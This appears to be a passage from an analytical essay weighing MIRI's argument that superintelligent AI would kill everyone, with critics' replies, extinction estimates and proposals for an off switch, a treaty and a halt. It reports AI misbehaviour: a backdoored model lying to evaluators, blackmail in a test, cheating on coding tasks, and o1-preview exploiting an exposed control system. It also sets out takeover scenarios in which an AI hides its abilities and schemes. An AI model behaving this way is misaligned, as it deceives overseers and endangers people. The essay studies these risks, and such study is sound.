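The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had earlier accused Yudkowsky of moving from "you have to get this right the first time" to "you can't learn anything beforehand". In the 2026 post Yudkowsky denies holding the second view. He thinks people will learn something from weaker AIs, but not nearly enough. NASA, for example, learned a great deal from earlier probes and still lost the Mars Observer in 1993. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, replied that the danger depends heavily on how well people use those weaker AIs to prepare, and that the post doesn't help anyone estimate this. Marks is right. If anyone builds an AI that could take over, there will be a first critical try, but we can't work out from that alone whether the chance of failure is 10% or 90%.

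### How AI models have behaved

The evidence in MIRI's essay is now old. It cites Sydney, the erratic 2023 version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as a glimpse of what lies beneath a chatbot's polished manner. It also cites *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper in which Anthropic's researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions. The model kept them secret during evaluations and clumsily calculated when to lie so that the company would release it. This showed that a model could hide an aim, but the researchers had planted the aim themselves. Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, reported similar behaviour in OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024.

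By late 2025 the book's online supplement had a longer list, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test, regular cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and antisemitic posts by Grok. Yudkowsky and Soares took these as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour is rare and human-like. That is a fair objection to the word "alien", but a reader of their post pointed out that a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. One commenter on MIRI's text cited Anthropic's figures to argue that cheating had fallen as training methods improved, even though the models had become more capable.

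The cheating supports MIRI's point about relentless pursuit of a task better than its fear of hidden aims. The models were trying to pass the tests they were given, though in ways nobody wanted, whereas an AI with hidden aims would behave well until it had a chance to seize power.

### Evidence that could count against MIRI

Barnett and colleagues say no observation could prove Yudkowsky and Soares wrong. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning would justify suspecting anyone. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should think so without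 specific evidence.

A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a September 2025 post by Yudkowsky, Soares and a LessWrong moderator, made a similar complaint. The commenter said that when an AI is hard to steer, pessimists say they predicted this from their principles, but they don't become less pessimistic if the problem turns out to have an ordinary cause and an easy fix.

Good behaviour deserves little weight if an AI is skilled enough to fake it. But MIRI says that the first AIs to try deceiving their evaluators are "relatively bad" at it. If so, watching them for a long time without uncovering a plot is evidence that those models aren't plotting, though it is much weaker evidence about ASI. If MIRI counts Sydney's outbursts as evidence, it should also count the millions of uneventful conversations.

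The charge is too strong as applied to MIRI's essay, which makes some predictions about systems weaker than ASI. MIRI expects AI to look more goal-oriented as it takes on longer tasks, and deception to become a more serious problem as AI becomes more capable. If models deceived less as they became more capable, and researchers could still detect deception when it occurred, that would count against MIRI.

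## From wrong goals to extinction, and the call for a worldwide halt

MIRI argues that an ASI would very probably have the wrong goals. In its fourth claim, MIRI rejects the hope that such an ASI would ignore people, trade with them or set a small part of the world aside for them. In its fifth, MIRI asks governments to stop anyone from building ASI.

### How indifference could kill

MIRI compares people facing an ASI to the crabgrass on a construction site, which builders dig up because they want the ground, not because they hate the crabgrass. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and people live on air, water, food and sunlight that an ASI could use for something else. An ASI might also want to get rid of potential rivals. People couldn't beat it themselves, but they could build another ASI with different goals, and the first would probably prevent that if it had an easy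 way to do so.

People could also die as a side effect. If an ASI thought at superhuman speed and built machines that copied themselves, the heat and waste from its projects could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months. This growth is easy to underestimate, since thirty doublings turn one machine into more than a billion. People could die this way even if the AI didn't fear them or run short of anything, as long as it kept building and didn't care what happened to them.

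MIRI bases its argument that an ASI would win mostly on the ASI's speed of thought, but also on its tactics. An ASI would have no reason to reveal its abilities or fight fairly. It could hide, or make itself indispensable, while it prepared several attacks, only one of which would have to work.

MIRI admits that nobody can predict what an ASI would want, just as someone watching human evolution could hardly have guessed that people would end up preferring frozen ice cream to melted. But this uncertainty doesn't make a good outcome as likely as a bad one. MIRI compares the situation to a lottery in which most tickets lose, because it thinks most of the goals an ASI could have would leave no room for human life. This is a good reply to anyone who calls the odds fifty-fifty out of ignorance. It doesn't establish the real odds, though, because developers don't draw a goal at random. They train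 AIs on human writing and reward them for being helpful, and the odds of a good outcome depend on how much that training achieves.

### Trading with a superintelligence

Some optimists expect AIs to keep people around because trade benefits both sides. They cite David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which Yudkowsky illustrates with two imaginary countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia has to work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so both gain even though Freedonia is faster at making both goods.

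The calculation assumes that both countries' workers go on existing and that neither country can take the other's land. The first assumption failed for many horses. Once cars could do the same work more cheaply, it often didn't pay to feed horses, and many were sent to glue factories. *on comparative advantage and agi*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but not what anyone gets paid, so wages may be too low to live on. An ASI could compare what people produce with what its own machines could produce from the same land and sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people came out ahead, and Ricardo's law gives no reason to expect that they would.

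### Whether anyone would survive

Yudkowsky argues that an ASI with vast resources would have no reason to give up even a tiny part of them to keep people alive if it didn't share that goal. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an ASI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost no energy. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77. That is about the same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion, and he still won't send it to you.

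Yudkowsky is answering people who think the solar system is so big that alignment doesn't matter. He points out that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An ASI that cared about people could therefore sustain them even in a much smaller solar system. Arnault could spend $77 on anything "if he wanted to", and Yudkowsky argues that human survival likewise depends almost entirely on whether the ASI wants to spare people.

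He also does not expect companies to settle for an AI that takes a few gigawatts and stops, because persistent AIs are more profitable. In one of OpenAI's security tests, its o1-preview model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. When the program failed to start, the model scanned the network, found a control system that someone had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy that printed the text.

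Ryan Greenblatt, who criticized MIRI's claims about speed, thinks an AI might care just enough about people to spare them. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, the chance of human extinction would be about 25%, and on average about half of all people would die. Sparing people would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually reach. Even a very slight motive might therefore be enough to keep people alive, though they might have to live in shelters while the oceans boiled.

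Greenblatt thinks the AIs would be about 85% likely to have such a motive. Training might leave them with some concern for people, or they might expect a reward from others who cared, such as aliens they met later. He thinks the motive wouldn't be enough in about a fifth of these cases, because the AIs were impatient, were racing one another, or never acted on it. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8). After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want people dead and about 5% for killing during the takeover.

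These are guesses, and Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort". One reader of the post put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. The reader argued that if developers could make an AI care about real people in a way that survived superintelligence, they would probably have aligned it well enough to prevent the takeover. An AI with a botched version of that concern might be content to run crude simulations of people who praised it all day. Nobody has evidence from a comparable system that could settle this.

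Commenters on MIRI's LessWrong text had a similar argument about monkeys. One defended the essay, saying that people had destroyed the habitats of monkeys and apes without particularly wanting to. Another replied that people spend more than a billionth of their resources (only about $100,000 a year) on monkeys, and that the same share of an AI's resources could prevent human extinction. The defender didn't think anyone could count on an AI being even that kind, and complained of a "missing mood". The defender added that the wolves of 20,000 years ago wouldn't have chosen a future in which people bred them into dogs, so nobody should find that sort of survival reassuring.

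Greenblatt doesn't find it reassuring either. He expects that people would lose control of the future, and he doesn't think anyone should act very differently depending on whether a takeover would kill 25% of people or 90%. MIRI's claim that everyone would die is less well supported than its claim that a takeover would be a catastrophe, but the second claim is enough to justify trying to prevent a takeover.

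### Whether AIs would respect property

In the same comments, Roko Mijic questioned whether a takeover would happen. Mijic expects many AI firms to compete with one another, overseen by governments that have their own AI. If a cat-food company stopped making cat food to try to conquer the world, its competitors would take its customers and the authorities would stop it. Mijic argues that AIs would keep property rights for the same reason people do, because a world of theft and murder leaves nearly everyone worse off. They wouldn't need good motives, since most people also work mainly for the money. Mijic thinks that slowing AI down or putting it under central control would only make it easier for somebody to seize power.

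Mijic admits that AIs could settle on a system of property that excludes humans, as people exclude farm animals, but thinks it would be hard to get there gradually from today's laws. Several commenters thought it would be easy, pointing out that white Americans had respected one another's property while treating enslaved Africans as property. A group can protect its members and rob everyone else if it is strong enough and can tell who belongs, and AIs could easily tell humans from AIs. Many AIs might also be copies of one model with the same goals, so they could conspire much more easily than rival companies can.

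Mijic asked why societies don't rob pensioners, who don't work either. Commenters answered that workers expect to grow old and that pensioners have relatives who care about them. AIs might have no such reason to protect people. Mijic also suggested giving everyone AI advocates that would watch and report on one another. This could work if people could check the reports and punish any AI that betrayed them.

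Mijic is right that a single AI would find it much harder to seize power if many others opposed it, and MIRI neglects this. But competition among AIs protects people only while the AIs need them or people can enforce their own rights. It might even make things worse, because an AI in a close race might lose if it accepted the small delay that sparing people requires.

### An off switch first, then a ban

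MIRI wants governments to make building an off switch their immediate priority. Governments would identify the organisations capable of advanced AI work, track the hardware, and allow such work only at a limited number of secure, monitored sites. They would also agree in advance on who can order a shutdown and how to carry it out. These steps would not commit them to a shutdown. MIRI hopes that people who oppose a ban will support an off switch because it would also help with smaller accidents, such as bots spreading misinformation during a health emergency.

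An off switch would prevent extinction only if people used it in time, so MIRI eventually wants a worldwide ban on developing ASI until researchers can align it. MIRI thinks alignment could easily take several generations.

MIRI disagrees with the many people who want a responsible country or company to build ASI first. It argues that whoever builds ASI will not control it, so it makes no difference whether the builder is a democracy or a dictatorship, and supervision by the United States and a few allies would not be enough. This follows if alignment is as hopeless as MIRI thinks, but anyone who thinks careful developers have a fair chance of success has a reason to care who builds ASI first.

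MIRI also opposes waiting for a clearer warning. Nobody knows how to recognize the point of no return in advance, and a dangerous AI might hide its abilities until it was too late. A company that discovered its AI was dangerous could stop its own work but not its competitors'. A shutdown will also cost more as the economy comes to depend more on AI.

MIRI rejects a crash research programme because too few people can recognize a deadly proposal. It also doubts that the programme's managers would let those people reject every proposal if none was good enough. The same shortage would hamper research during a ban, but a ban would leave time to train more experts.

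### The case against halting now

In *Comments on MIRI's The Problem*, Peter McCluskey agrees that an off switch is the most urgent task. He also wants governments to prepare for a halt, but he doesn't want a long one now. He thinks a halt would be expensive and might drive development onto a black market with no safety rules. When legal work resumed, it might go faster and less carefully than if it had never stopped.

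McCluskey also expects a halt to become easier as AI approaches human ability. He thinks at least half of the difficulty is that most voters and politicians believe AI progress is hype. He is about 85% confident that some AI will be able to persuade most voters that AI is a bigger concern than nuclear weapons before any AI can conquer the world. An AI about as capable as Elon Musk might warn its developers against building a smarter one, because the smarter one could threaten its goals too. McCluskey would therefore require companies to ask their best AIs regularly how risky the next one would be. He would also prepare for several years of restrictions on AIs that act independently, while exempting tool-like systems with short-term goals.

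McCluskey and MIRI could both be right about how the difficulty of stopping AI changes over time, since the public may become more willing to stop it while its growing role in the economy makes stopping more expensive. Asking the AIs would be easy, but an AI that wanted a successor could lie. McCluskey's plan works best if progress is gradual enough for people to see the danger and act. If progress is faster than that, MIRI's plan would be safer, provided governments can make a ban work.

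### From a short request to a draft treaty

MIRI's governance researchers have since developed the call for a halt in much more detail. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list about 400 research questions and compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under a halt, high if the US government races for dominance or leaves companies mostly alone, and medium if countries hold AI back by threatening to sabotage one another's projects, though they rate the risk of war as high in that last case. They acknowledge that a halt is hard to achieve, delays AI's benefits and isn't a complete strategy. They mainly ask governments to "preserve the option to halt".

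In November 2025 the team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that other countries would join. The team estimates that a US pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else did.

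The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban is strict even by 2025 standards, since DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, took about four times the limit to train. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips, and inspectors would check how the known ones were being used.

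Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better training methods, although they call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it without anyone's approval. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so the restrictions would apply to a small group.

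In November 2025, the team thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that AI progress could undermine it. Once AI can do much of AI research, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. The team shared some of McCluskey's worry about secret projects. If leaders suspected one, they might have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it to build ASI themselves. The team also admitted there was no political will for the treaty, and suggested starting with measures that build trust and make AI projects more transparent.

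### What existed in December 2026

By early December 2026, governments and companies had taken only steps much smaller than a worldwide halt. Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

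On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A week later, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

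| What MIRI asks for | Closest step among these three |
|---|---|
| Identify the organisations involved | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to the audits |
| Track the hardware | None |
| Confine advanced work to monitored sites | Outside auditors for the six companies, with no limit on where they work |
| Agree on who can order a shutdown | None; Anthropic postponed only its own training |
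| Ban ASI development worldwide | Guterres's call for a framework, which is not a ban |

Audits could give governments some of the information they would need for an off switch, but they don't give anyone the power to use one. Anthropic's delay shows that a leading company can slow down voluntarily, though its competitors had not promised to wait. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In March 2026, according to MIRI's newsletter, several of its staff had planned to join a march in San Francisco calling on the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to promise to pause if every other major developer did the same.
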